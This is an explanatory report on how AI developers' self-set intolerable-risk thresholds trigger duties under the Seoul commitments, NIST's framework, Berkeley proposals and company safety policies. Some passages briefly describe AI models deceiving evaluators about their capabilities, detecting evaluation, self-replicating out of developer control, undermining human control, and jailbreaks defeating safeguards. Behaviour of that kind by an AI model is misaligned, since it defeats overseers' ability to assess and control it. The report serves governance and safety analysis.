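# How developers' own intolerable-risk thresholds trigger further obligations in AI governance

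## What an intolerable-risk threshold is and what duties it triggers

An intolerable-risk threshold is a level of risk, set in advance, that an AI developer says it will not accept unless it can adequately reduce the risk. The term is used in governing frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time, which companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic train and sell. The severe harms at issue are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI systems that escape human control or speed up AI research faster than people can supervise it. Governments have not agreed on how much of this risk is too much, so pledges and laws tend to let the developer set the threshold and to attach duties to whatever it writes down. For instance, signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must state and justify their own risk tiers.

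These policies are usually called safety frameworks. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed them in 2023, and the first company piloted one that September. In May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish their own. According to the December 2025 version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published one.

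### An if-then rule

Suppose a ferry company writes in its manual that its small boat stays in harbour when waves in the strait exceed two metres, unless the company can run its larger boat instead. Someone checks the wave height each morning. The rule has a condition (waves above two metres), a duty (do not sail) and a way to meet the duty without stopping the service (use the larger boat). The company chose the two-metre limit itself, on a calm day. Without the rule, a captain with two hundred passengers waiting on a rough morning could find reasons to think 2.3 metres is safe.

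Amazon has an AI rule that works the same way. A model crosses Amazon's threshold for CBRN weapons if it can give interactive, expert-level instruction that is materially better than what public research and existing tools offer, and good enough for a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy such a weapon. Specialists call that extra help "uplift". If Amazon's tests show that a model has crossed the threshold, the development team must add safety measures to keep users from getting this help from the model, and security measures to keep outsiders from stealing the model or removing its protections.

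The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, gives a practical reason for fixing the limit early in ​its 2025 brief, *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. Protection against weapons and cyber risks can take a lot of time and money to prepare, so a developer has to start well before release. The Forum adds that without a written limit, decisions about safety measures become more ad hoc.

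The word "threshold" does two jobs in rules like Amazon's, and it helps to separate them. It marks the point where the duty starts, and it marks the point where the developer has done enough. Write *C* for the capability that tests find in a model and *c\** for the limit on capability. Write *R* for the residual risk, the risk that remains once safeguards are in place, and *r\** for the most residual risk the developer will accept. The complete rule is then:

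- if *C* ≥ *c\**, add safeguards;
- release the model only if *R* ≤ *r\**.

A filter that blocks dangerous requests does not make the underlying model less capable, so a developer cannot tell from capability tests alone whether it has added enough protection. The developer must judge *R* separately and compare it with a separate limit. Amazon describes the threshold *c\** in some detail, but describes what is required once a model crosses it only as "appropriate safeguards".

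### Compute, risk and capability thresholds

Developers and governments can state an intolerable-risk threshold in several ways, each of which trades ease of measurement against closeness to the harm people care about.

A **compute threshold** is an amount of computation used to train a model. It is easy to understand and measure, and it is loosely related to danger because models trained with more computation have so far tended to be more capable. But better algorithms let developers build a dangerous model with less computation than before, so a compute threshold can miss small, harmful models and include large, harmless ones. The Frontier Model Forum concludes that compute works at best as an initial filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look.

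A **risk threshold** states the likelihood and severity of harm together. A hypothetical one might allow no more than a one-in-a-million chance per year that the model contributes to an event that kills a thousand people. Risk thresholds address what is at stake more directly than any other type of threshold. Aviation regulators can use them, for example by setting a maximum probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, because they have long records of flights and failures. AI developers have no such record, the failures they fear may be unprecedented, and the outcome depends on how millions of people use the model. An estimate for an event that has never happened could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred, enough to separate a model comfortably inside the example limit from one well outside it. The Forum holds that risk thresholds involve hard value judgements and call for a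 multilateral discussion, which is difficult to reconcile with each company setting its own.

A **capability threshold** is defined by something a model can do, which serves as a proxy for risk. The Forum's example is a model that can give clear instructions for synthesising a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Testers can check for this by giving the model relevant tasks, which is easier than estimating the probability of mass death. But capability alone doesn't account for who gets access, under what controls, and what else an attacker would need. Despite this limitation, most developers use capability thresholds. METR found them in nine of the twelve policies, all except those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA.

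Precision varies widely within that group. Microsoft rates each tracked capability as low, medium, high or critical using qualitative descriptions, and argues that this gives it flexibility while the science is immature. Magic, which builds coding models, includes figures. One of its cyber criteria is a model that cuts an expert attacker's cost of finding new vulnerabilities, or of breaking critical infrastructure, by at least a factor of ten. xAI comes closest to a simple numerical threshold. It will deploy only systems that answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry benchmark.

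That last figure measures how well the safeguards hold, not what the model is capable of. A model with deep knowledge of pathogens would pass as long as it refused often enough. Anyone with the benchmark can check the result, but nobody can work out from it how much harm the remaining answers could do. A precise limit can miss the risk that matters, so a vaguer one is not always worse.

The Forum also describes outcome-based thresholds, which a developer sets by starting from a catastrophe it wants to prevent and working back to the scenarios that would produce it. Meta uses this approach.

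### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit. The first sixteen companies to sign were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Cohere, Mistral AI, G42, Naver, IBM, Inflection AI, Samsung Electronics, Zhipu.ai and the Technology Innovation Institute. The signatories promised to show how they were meeting the commitments by publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France. AGORA's archive copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered paragraphs.

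Under Paragraph I, companies are to assess the risks of their models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They should consider what the model can do, the setting in which they develop and deploy it, how well their safeguards work and, where appropriate, the results of outside evaluators.

Under Paragraph II, companies are to set out the thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". They must assess whether a model has breached those thresholds and monitor how close it is to doing so. Companies should define the thresholds with input from trusted actors, including their home governments as appropriate, and in line with any relevant international agreements those governments have joined. They should also explain how they decided on the thresholds and give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose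 an intolerable risk. A note at the end of the text allows companies to base thresholds on capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards, deployment contexts or other relevant factors, provided someone can assess whether a breach has occurred.

Under Paragraph III, companies are to explain how they will identify and apply safeguards to stay within the limit, such as changes to a system's behaviour and strong security for unreleased model weights. The weights are the numbers a model has learned in training, so anyone who copies them has the model.

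Under Paragraph IV, companies must set out in advance the process they will follow if a model's risks meet or exceed the threshold. They may develop or deploy the model further only if they themselves assess that the residual risks would stay below the threshold. If no safeguards can keep the risks below it, they commit not to develop or deploy the model. Applying this rule requires a stated quantity to compare the residual risk with, but a company that has stated its limits only as capabilities does not have one.

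The remaining paragraphs cover maintenance and transparency. Under **paragraph V**, companies commit to keep investing in their ability to carry out the earlier commitments and to keep checking whether their safeguards are adequate. Under **paragraph VI**, they commit to assigning roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources internally. Under **paragraph VII**, they commit to being publicly transparent about implementation, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit. They should still share the more detailed information with trusted actors such as their home governments, again "as appropriate". Under **paragraph VIII**, they commit to explaining how, "if at all", governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing the risks and the framework.

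The commitments are fairly demanding for a short voluntary text, particularly paragraph IV, which commits companies to forgo a product under stated conditions. But they set no common threshold. One company could set its threshold at helping a novice, another at helping a national weapons programme, and both would comply. No body receives the frameworks, approves them or penalises a company that never writes one. By METR's count, ten of the sixteen original signatories had a published policy in December 2025, about ten months after the summit in France. The other six, IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai, did not appear on METR's list.

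The commitments also set a deadline for publishing a framework but not for acting on it. A company that discovers that a model already on the market breaches its threshold has no stated deadline for strengthening its safeguards or withdrawing the model. The signatories reserved the right to change their approaches as the science develops, provided they publicly explain why, so the thresholds can change too.

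### Five questions to ask of any threshold

Each company or legislature can fill these gaps differently, so two rules that both use the word "threshold" may have little else in common. The answers to five questions show how such rules differ.

1. **Who sets the level?** It may be the developer alone, the developer with a government's advice, or a regulator.
2. **How do they measure it?** A ferry company has a buoy. An AI developer has tests that may fail to draw out everything a model can do.
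3. **Who decides that a model has reached it?** A captain who loses a day's fares and a harbour master who does not may read the same buoy differently.
4. **What must then happen?** The answer runs from a further test to a complete stop, and should include how soon.
5. **What does the developer record, and for whom?** A log that only the owner reads serves a different purpose from one that goes to the coastguard.

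The Seoul text covers who decides whether a model has crossed a threshold in the least detail, and paragraph IV relies on the company's own assessment. The Frontier Model Forum also lists how to determine this as an open question.

When a developer's duties begin depends partly on the burden of proof. Amazon's duty begins when evaluations "demonstrate" that a model has crossed the threshold, so an inconclusive test does not trigger it. Under some of Google DeepMind's thresholds, an inconclusive test is enough, because a model reaches them when the company "cannot rule out" that it could significantly undermine human control. Because current tests are immature, many results will be inconclusive, and the choice between these two wordings could matter more than exactly where the threshold is set.

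### What the published policies require

METR recorded which elements appear in each of the twelve policies. Five of these elements either are duties that a threshold can trigger or support such duties.

| Duty | Policies that contain it | Policies that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment safeguards | 12 | none |
| Accountability and oversight | 12 | none |
| Security of model weights | 11 | Naver |
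| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |

These counts show only whether a policy includes a duty, so a vague sentence counts as much as a detailed procedure. Even so, policies include the more burdensome duties less often. All four companies whose policies lack a condition for halting development signed the Seoul commitments, in which they promised not to develop a model whose risks they could not keep below the threshold.

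The best-known of the twelve are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets capability thresholds and required safeguards, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which defines High and Critical levels. Google DeepMind and Meta have built on the same Seoul text in very different ways.

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). The company identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then defines each CCL as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause harm in one of those ways. The CCLs cover misuse (CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation), machine-learning research and, in a more exploratory form, misalignment, where a model itself might work against human control.

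For each CCL for misuse and for machine-learning research, the company recommends a level of security for the weights, on a scale in line with one from the research institute RAND. It recommends level 2 for the misuse CCLs and level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress. For a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team engaged in improving AI, at roughly comparable cost, it recommends level 4 but says the frontier AI field as a whole must take this on. The duty at the most dangerous of these levels is therefore a recommendation that depends on competitors. The acceleration CCL is weak in a different way, because a model meets it only after the acceleration has happened. It applies to a model that "has been used" to speed up AI development, with progress already well above historical rates as a result.

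For deployment, Google DeepMind requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the safeguards are good enough. Staff develop safeguards such as refusal training, monitoring, user verification and patches for jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions), then test them with automated evaluations and simulated attacks. An internal "appropriate governance function" reviews the case, and the model can be released externally only if that body finds the case adequate. For machine-learning research capabilities, this requirement also covers large-scale internal use, which is sensible because a model can automate research without being released to customers. Material updates to the case after release also require review. The review is a triggered duty of oversight, though an internal one, as well as a condition for halting deployment.

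The governance body assesses whether safeguards have reduced the increase in the likelihood of severe harm to "an acceptable level". The capability limit is defined in detail, but the limit on residual risk is not defined beyond the word "acceptable".

Meta's Frontier AI Framework starts from catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological weapons, and under each it describes threat scenarios concrete enough to test. In one cyber scenario, a model automatically finds and exploits flaws in popular, well-protected software for far less than the black-market price. Teams of human experts would need a month or more to find these flaws. A model's risk is moderate or high depending on how much uplift it gives towards a scenario, and critical if it would uniquely enable one.

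Meta's rule for halting development is unusually direct. If a model reaches the critical threshold and Meta cannot mitigate the risk, "we will stop development". Meta does not specify in that clause who decides whether either condition is met. It also limits access to a critical model to a small number of experts, with protection against hacking as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". This wording allows Meta to consider cost when protecting the models it ranks as most dangerous. At the high level, Meta limits access to a core research team.

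The two companies also measure uplift from different baselines. Google DeepMind's baseline for its CBRN threshold excludes generative AI, so a capable rival model does not change the threshold. Meta's critical threshold requires that a model "uniquely" enable a scenario. Read literally, this means that a model no longer meets the threshold once another freely available model enables the same scenario, even though the danger to the public has not fallen. Amazon's comparison with "existing tools" can be read the same way. The rationale for both tests is that withholding a model prevents little harm if attackers can use another one. But if every developer reasons this way, each release weakens the case for restraint in the next.

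### The White House accord and the Paris Call

Two political agreements from late 2026 cover much of the same ground as Seoul, with more emphasis on audits and incidents than on limits.

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page agreement with President Trump. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", while Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether a model behaves as intended), have an internal team check those controls, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have a committee of independent directors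 oversee all of this.

None of the clauses quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) obliges a company to name a level of risk or capability that it will not accept. The companies agree to monitor cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, but not to act when a threat reaches a particular level. An "issue" triggers a duty to remediate, but the quoted clauses do not define the term. This limits the external auditor, who must assess whether the controls "are operating as intended", because controls can do so even on a model that is too dangerous to release. Duball reports that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism and that Trump described the agreement as "morally binding".

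The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November 2026, signed by six countries (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) cites the Seoul commitments as part of its groundwork. It commits policymakers, researchers and developers to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, "building on existing frameworks". That framework could one day include common thresholds, but for now "there are no shared risk limits", as Stanciuc reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). The French safety group CeSIA has complained that the declaration is too weak.

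The developers' duties listed in ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) also include no individual thresholds. Developers are to disclose the capabilities, limitations and known risks of their systems, let qualified independent experts evaluate them, strengthen internal oversight, and set up mechanisms to interrupt a system's operation. Such a mechanism supplies the action in an if-then rule, but the summary gives no condition under which a developer has to use it.

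Five of the ten companies (Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI) had already promised at Seoul to set their own thresholds. Google and Meta had made the same promise but did not sign in Paris, and neither did the US and Chinese governments. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that the declaration remains open to new signatories and that it is not yet clear how anyone will enforce it.

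## Risk-management standards: from a stated tolerance to a decision to proceed or stop

The Paris Call includes a mechanism for interrupting an AI system but no condition for using that mechanism. The older *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) has both, although a reader has to piece them together from different chapters. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it as a voluntary guide for organisations that develop, deploy or acquire AI systems.

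### NIST's route from tolerance to decision

The framework has four parts (govern, map, measure and manage), each made up of numbered outcomes for an organisation to achieve. In NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the route from a limit to a decision runs as follows:

1. Under **Map 1.5**, the organisation determines and documents its risk tolerance, meaning how much risk it is ready to bear to achieve its objectives.
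2. After mapping the system's uses and likely effects, it makes an initial "go/no-go" decision on whether to design, develop or deploy the system.
3. Under **Measure 2.6**, it evaluates the system and demonstrates that the residual risk does not exceed the tolerance.
4. Under **Manage 1.1**, it determines whether the system achieves its purpose and whether development or deployment should proceed.
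5. Under **Manage 1.4**, it documents the risk that remains for the system's end users and for the organisations that acquire it.

The steps form an if-then rule when read in this order, but Manage 1.1, which covers the decision to proceed, does not mention the tolerance. The comparison between risk and tolerance is in Measure 2.6. NIST says that its actions are not a checklist and not necessarily a sequence, and that organisations may apply only the categories they choose. A company could therefore adopt Manage 1.1, skip Measure 2.6 and proceed because the product works well.

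NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), the framework's opening chapter, uses firmer wording. If a system presents unacceptable risk, "development and deployment should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage the risk sufficiently. Its examples of unacceptable risk are imminent significant harm, severe harm that is already occurring, and the presence of catastrophic risks. The guidance covers both development and release, while four of the twelve company policies in METR's survey do not cover both.

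The decision then depends on what counts as "unacceptable", and NIST deliberately leaves the tolerance to others. Laws and industry rules may set one, and where none exist, the organisation should define a "reasonable" tolerance itself. NIST's example of catastrophic risk seems to set a minimum standard that applies whatever a company has written, but NIST doesn't say how probable the catastrophe must be. A model with a one-in-a-billion chance of contributing to a catastrophe and a model with a one-in-a-hundred chance both carry some catastrophic risk. Frontier AI seems to be a case where people have not worked out how to specify a tolerance, and NIST concedes that a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable in such cases.

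The organisation's executives take responsibility for decisions about risk, and most of the records stay inside the organisation. Informing end users about residual risk does little for the potential victims of a biological attack, most of whom will never have used the model. NIST is now revising the framework. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change, but removing them does not affect how a stated tolerance leads to a decision.

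### Berkeley's profiles

A profile adapts a general framework to one kind of technology. Researchers at UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity wrote the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025). This is version 1.1, the profile's first annual update according to CITRIS's *Policy Lab helps craft new standards on AI risks, ethics*. In 2026, Madkour and colleagues at the same centre added a profile for agentic AI, which carries out tasks with little human intervention.

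The agentic profile keeps NIST's numbering but is more demanding under each number. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) reports that the profile's version of Map 1.5 has developers define several tiers of risk below their intolerable "red lines", using clear, measurable categories based on what the system can do. A company could satisfy NIST's Map 1.5 with a sentence such as "we accept only low risk", which no test result could contradict. With measurable tiers, it can attach a decision to each one, such as further tests at the lowest, release to vetted customers at the next and a halt at the red line. The tiers below the red line also give the company time to prepare.

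### Where Berkeley would set the levels

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) proposed levels for such tiers in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, partly to help companies keep the promise they had made at Seoul. They want thresholds that are "good, not perfect" and that err on the side of safety, since reliable risk estimates may take a long time to develop. They recommend that developers leave a safety margin below the point of severe harm and take particular care over models whose weights they plan to publish, because they cannot withdraw the weights afterwards. They would also set some thresholds without taking safeguards into account, because users can bypass safeguards with jailbreaks or remove them by retraining the model. This is stricter than the Seoul text, under which adequate safeguards can make a severe risk tolerable.

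They measure an increase in risk primarily against what people can do without AI, so, as with Google DeepMind's baseline, a rival's release does not loosen the threshold. But they don't want every detectable increase to count as intolerable, because developers would then have a reason to run less sensitive tests. A small increase should prompt a closer look, and a "substantial" one should cross the threshold.

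They also think companies should not set the levels alone. They cite a survey by Uuk and colleagues in which 51 to 78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should set such thresholds, and almost 97% thought it technically feasible for a breach to trigger an immediate halt. In their scheme, regulators set the acceptable severity of harm, and developers must show that their models stay within it.

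The paper covers eight categories of risk, several of which rarely appear in company frameworks. The thresholds below are shortened.

| Risk category | Proposed threshold |
|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | The model is substantially more useful for an attack than baseline sources such as scientific literature |
| Cyber operations | It can help create novel or highly sophisticated attacks, or exposes targets that were previously unaffected |
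| Model autonomy | It can replicate itself or copy itself out of the developer's control, or substantially accelerates AI research |
| Persuasion and manipulation | It enables fraud that outpaces existing techniques, or misinformation that causes immediate severe harm |
| Deception | It can substantially and persistently deceive evaluators about its capabilities or safety |
| Toxicity | It generates illegal toxic content on request, or its output incites large-scale violence |
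| Discrimination | Its bias exceeds accepted industry standards and leads to substantially unequal outcomes |
| Socioeconomic disruption | It can displace many jobs without adequate mitigation, leaving large groups in poverty |

Some of these thresholds would trigger too late. The paper's aim is to prevent intolerable harm, but nobody can establish that a model's output has incited large-scale violence until the violence has happened. Raman and colleagues also write that if self-replication is the red line, the threshold should be several levels before it, yet their table gives self-replication itself as a threshold for autonomy. The broader categories are also contested. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites the Berkeley proposals alongside work by Yeung, who sees significant difficulties in translating harms such as discrimination into the terms of risk management.

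For some risks, crossing a threshold requires the developer only to manage the risk more actively, not to stop. The paper mostly leaves open which duty goes with which threshold.

### The CBRN case study

The weapons case is the most precise. It relies on human uplift studies, in which participants carry out tasks such as planning a fictitious attack. One group has the internet, and the other has the internet and the model. Experts score the plans without having to estimate how many people might die, and the difference between the groups is the model's uplift. Under the Berkeley proposal, a model poses an intolerable risk if, at any relevant stage of an attack, it does any of the following:

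- adds at least 25 percentage points to an attacker's probability of success;
- adds at least 25 points, on a scale of 0 to 100, to a measure such as the accuracy or completeness of the plan;
- takes a non-expert at least halfway to expert performance, provided that the gain is at least 10 points.

Suppose non-experts score an average of 20 without the model and experts score an average of 60. Halfway between them is 40, so a 20-point gain crosses the threshold under the third test but is too small for the second. If experts averaged 36, an 8-point gain would reach halfway but fall short of the 10-point minimum.

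Raman and colleagues chose these levels by comparison with Anthropic's. Anthropic's "yellow line" was a 25% absolute increase in accuracy, and its "red line" was a non-expert performing at the level of an expert. The Berkeley threshold is at about the yellow line, which leaves a margin before expert performance.

Small studies give wide confidence intervals, so one might estimate a gain of 18 points with an interval from 8 to 28. The average is below the 25-point threshold, but the top of the interval is above it. The paper allows a developer to base its test on either number, but adds in a footnote that an interval overlapping the threshold should trigger more work with a larger sample. An inconclusive result therefore creates a duty to keep testing, whereas under Amazon's "demonstrate" wording it would trigger nothing.

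The case study doesn't explain how much danger a 25-point gain adds. It could add a lot if hundreds of people are trying to build a weapon, but very little if nobody can obtain the materials. The case study acknowledges this and sets the threshold conservatively because it lacks reliable estimates of the risk.

### Starting from the harm instead

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) work in the opposite direction in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. They propose that a company or regulator first decide what likelihood and severity of harm are acceptable, and they describe two ways to use that decision.

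In **direct use**, the company estimates the risk before a major decision, such as starting a large training run or releasing a model, and compares the estimate with the limit. If the estimate is too high, the company adds safeguards and estimates again. Other industries usually apply their limits this way. Crossing the limit could also trigger a duty to notify the board or a regulator, who might have a veto, or to commission further outside tests.

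In **indirect use**, the risk threshold helps to set a capability threshold, in three steps:

1. Define the risk threshold.
2. Build a risk model, which maps the pathways from a capability, such as giving instructions for acquiring a biological weapon, to deaths or economic damage.
3. Find the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the threshold unless safeguards were in place. That level becomes the capability threshold.

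From then on, the company tests for the capability. It has already done the harder work of connecting the capability to the risk.

The argument for using a risk threshold directly to decide whether to proceed is that it addresses the harm itself. A capability threshold may go out of date or cover a capability that turns out to be harmless. Using a risk threshold directly also commits the company to act on its risk estimate, and sets the acceptable level of risk before the company has a finished product to defend. The company remains free to choose the cheapest safeguards that work.

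The main objection is that the risk estimates are poor, because there are few past incidents to draw on and researchers don't understand well why AI systems fail. A clear limit also tells staff who want to release a model how low the estimate must be, and the uncertainty makes it easier for them to produce one that qualifies. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that separate assessors each judge one stage of an attack so that none of them controls the overall estimate.

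Indirect use bases the routine decision on capability tests, whose results are much less uncertain. It can also make different thresholds consistent. A company that sets its cyber and biological thresholds separately may accept far more risk in one area than in the other without noticing, but deriving both from the same limit on deaths would expose the difference. Indirect use also accounts for the likelihood of harm. In 2024, companies seemed to ask mainly whether a capability could cause a catastrophe, which can make thresholds too strict if attackers face other obstacles.

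But this approach still relies on unreliable risk estimates, now at the earlier step of setting the capability threshold. Anyone who wants a lenient threshold can get one by assuming a low risk at each level of capability, although it is less obvious how that assumption will affect a particular release. A risk model that covers only a few key scenarios will also miss the risk from others.

Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds mainly indirectly, with direct use as a supplement. In both cases, they want the thresholds to "inform", not "determine", decisions until risk estimates improve. A company might therefore calculate that its capability threshold allows too much risk and keep it anyway, because the capability has large benefits or because the company has good reason to distrust the calculation. That is defensible given how weak the evidence is, but it also allows some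 of the motivated reasoning that a limit fixed in advance is meant to prevent. A duty to notify a regulator would help, since someone without a product to sell would then see the calculation. Koessler and colleagues describe regulators as the most legitimate actors to define the limit.

Practice has not moved far in this direction. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that developers still rely mostly on capability thresholds and inconsistent baselines. Outside assessors have started to check whether a company connects each risk tolerance to a measurable warning sign, and each warning sign to a standard that its safeguards must meet. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) contains criteria for both connections. The warning sign should also match the tests that the company actually runs, to leave as little as possible to discretion.

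### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a mass-casualty attack, and that the chance without the model is 1 in 20,000. Over 20,000 years, we would expect one attack without the model, and the limit allows two. A model without safeguards would therefore stay within the limit only if it no more than doubled the chance.

Now suppose safeguards remove 90% of the risk the model adds. A model that would multiply the chance by 11 without them would add ten attacks to the original one. The safeguards prevent nine of the ten, which leaves two attacks in total, so the model is just within the limit.

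The general rule uses *L* for the limit, *B* for the baseline and *s* for the share of the added risk that safeguards remove. The largest permitted factor *m* is:

*m* = 1 + (*L*/*B* − 1) / (1 − *s*)

A developer that doubts its estimates can add a safety margin, which the EU's Code of Practice also requires. A 20% margin lowers the working limit from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 12,500, or from 2 attacks to 1.6 in 20,000 years.

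| Working limit | Permitted factor without safeguards | Permitted factor if safeguards remove 90% of the added risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 11 |
| 1 in 12,500 (20% margin) | 1.6 | 7 |

Turning a factor into a capability threshold requires matching it to a test result. If an untrained team's attacks succeed 1% of the time and the number of attempts stays the same, a model that raises the success rate to 7% multiplies the risk by seven. With safeguards and the margin, the capability threshold is then a gain of 6 percentage points. A model would not meet Berkeley's test for the probability of success until the gain reached 25 points, when the risk would be 26 times the baseline. A threshold that looks cautious on a test scale can therefore allow a large proportional increase in risk when the starting probability is low.

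### The inputs that nobody can measure well

**The baseline** is a guess about something that has rarely or never happened. Raman and colleagues mention a Gryphon Scientific study which estimated that an accidental laboratory release could cause a global pandemic once every 560 to 13,000 years. Other researchers heavily contested even that range. In the worked example, an error of only a factor of four would change the decision. If the true baseline is 1 in 10,000, it already reaches the limit and no increase is acceptable. If it is 1 in 40,000, a model with the same safeguards could multiply the chance by 31.

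**The effect of the model** is hard to infer from a study with volunteers, because an attack has several stages and small gains at each can compound. If an attack has five independent stages and each succeeds half the time, the attacker has about a 3% chance of completing them all. If a model adds 20 percentage points at every stage, each gain is under Berkeley's 25-point limit, but the overall chance rises to about 17%. The real effect also depends on how many people try and what materials they can get. Koessler and colleagues note that companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments hold the intelligence about attackers. Neither has enough information to make the estimate alone.

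A model might also hide what it can do. Raman and colleagues tentatively propose a warning level for this risk, reached when a model correctly tells evaluation from real use at least 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They admit that a deceptive model could answer at random and stay at 50%.

**The strength of the safeguards** may matter most, because the calculation assumes they remove most of the added risk. The 20% margin allows a model to multiply the chance of an attack by at most seven before safeguards. If that model's safeguards remove 80% of the added risk instead of 90%, the total is 2.2 attacks in 20,000 years, which uses up the whole margin and exceeds the original limit. If someone publishes a jailbreak that defeats the safeguards completely, the total is seven.

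A risk threshold also needs to specify the period it covers and how to account for other developers. Koessler and colleagues note that a 12-month limit would suit the business cycle but could leave out a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. A limit on the total chance of an attack does not determine how much risk each company may add. If five developers each release a model that adds the permitted 1 in 20,000, and these risks sum, the total including the baseline becomes 3 in 10,000, three times the limit, even though each company calculated correctly. If companies count competitors' expected models in the baseline, each could justify recklessness by predicting that the others will be reckless.

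## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: capability thresholds and required safeguards

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, avoided most of these estimates by basing its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on capability thresholds. The first version took effect in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, it was the first safety framework of this kind that any company had published. Anthropic has revised the policy eight times since, and the most important revision changed what happens after a model reaches a threshold.

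### The original design

Each capability threshold came with an AI Safety Level (ASL) standard, a set of protections meant to be strong enough for a model with that capability. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm until it had measures that would keep the risks acceptable. If a model reached a threshold before the protections were ready, Anthropic had to hold the model back.

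Until May 2025, every Claude model ran under ASL-2, with Anthropic training the models to refuse dangerous requests about CBRN weapons and defending the weights against opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 also covers misuse and theft, but its protections have to hold against sophisticated non-state attackers.

Anthropic tested its models every three months and wanted a sixfold "scaling buffer", meaning that a model that passed should still be safe after a sixfold increase in scale. In an October 2024 review of how well it followed these rules, which is still on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late, had left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and could not predict the buffer with confidence. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, which seems fair for a three-day delay. But as part of its remedy,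 Anthropic itself extended the testing interval it had missed to six months, because it thought that rushed tests were worse tests.

Anthropic could change the pledge in the same way. Under the version 2.0 text reproduced in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of Anthropic's directors.

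### Activating ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first used ASL-3 on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The main worry was biological weapons. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical article published at the time, cites a TIME report that safety evaluators had found the model might be able to help novices build such weapons.

Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Opus 4, though it wrote that it had not yet determined whether the model needed it. Its policy requires the stronger standard if a model reaches a capability threshold, or if the company has not determined that the model is sufficiently far below the threshold.

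The difference from Amazon's rule is easier to see in symbols. Suppose tests place a model's capability somewhere between a low estimate *C₁* and a high estimate *C₂*, and write *m* for the distance that counts as "sufficiently far" below the threshold *c\**. Roughly, the duties begin when:

- *C₁* ≥ *c\** under Amazon's "demonstrate" wording;
- *C₂* > *c\** − *m* under Anthropic's.

If, for illustration, the threshold were 50 and the distance 10, a model that tests placed between 30 and 45 would trigger Anthropic's duty but not Amazon's. If better tests narrowed the range to between 33 and 38, neither duty would apply. Poor tests therefore trigger Anthropic's duty earlier and delay Amazon's, so only Anthropic's wording gives a company that wants to avoid the duty a reason to improve its tests.

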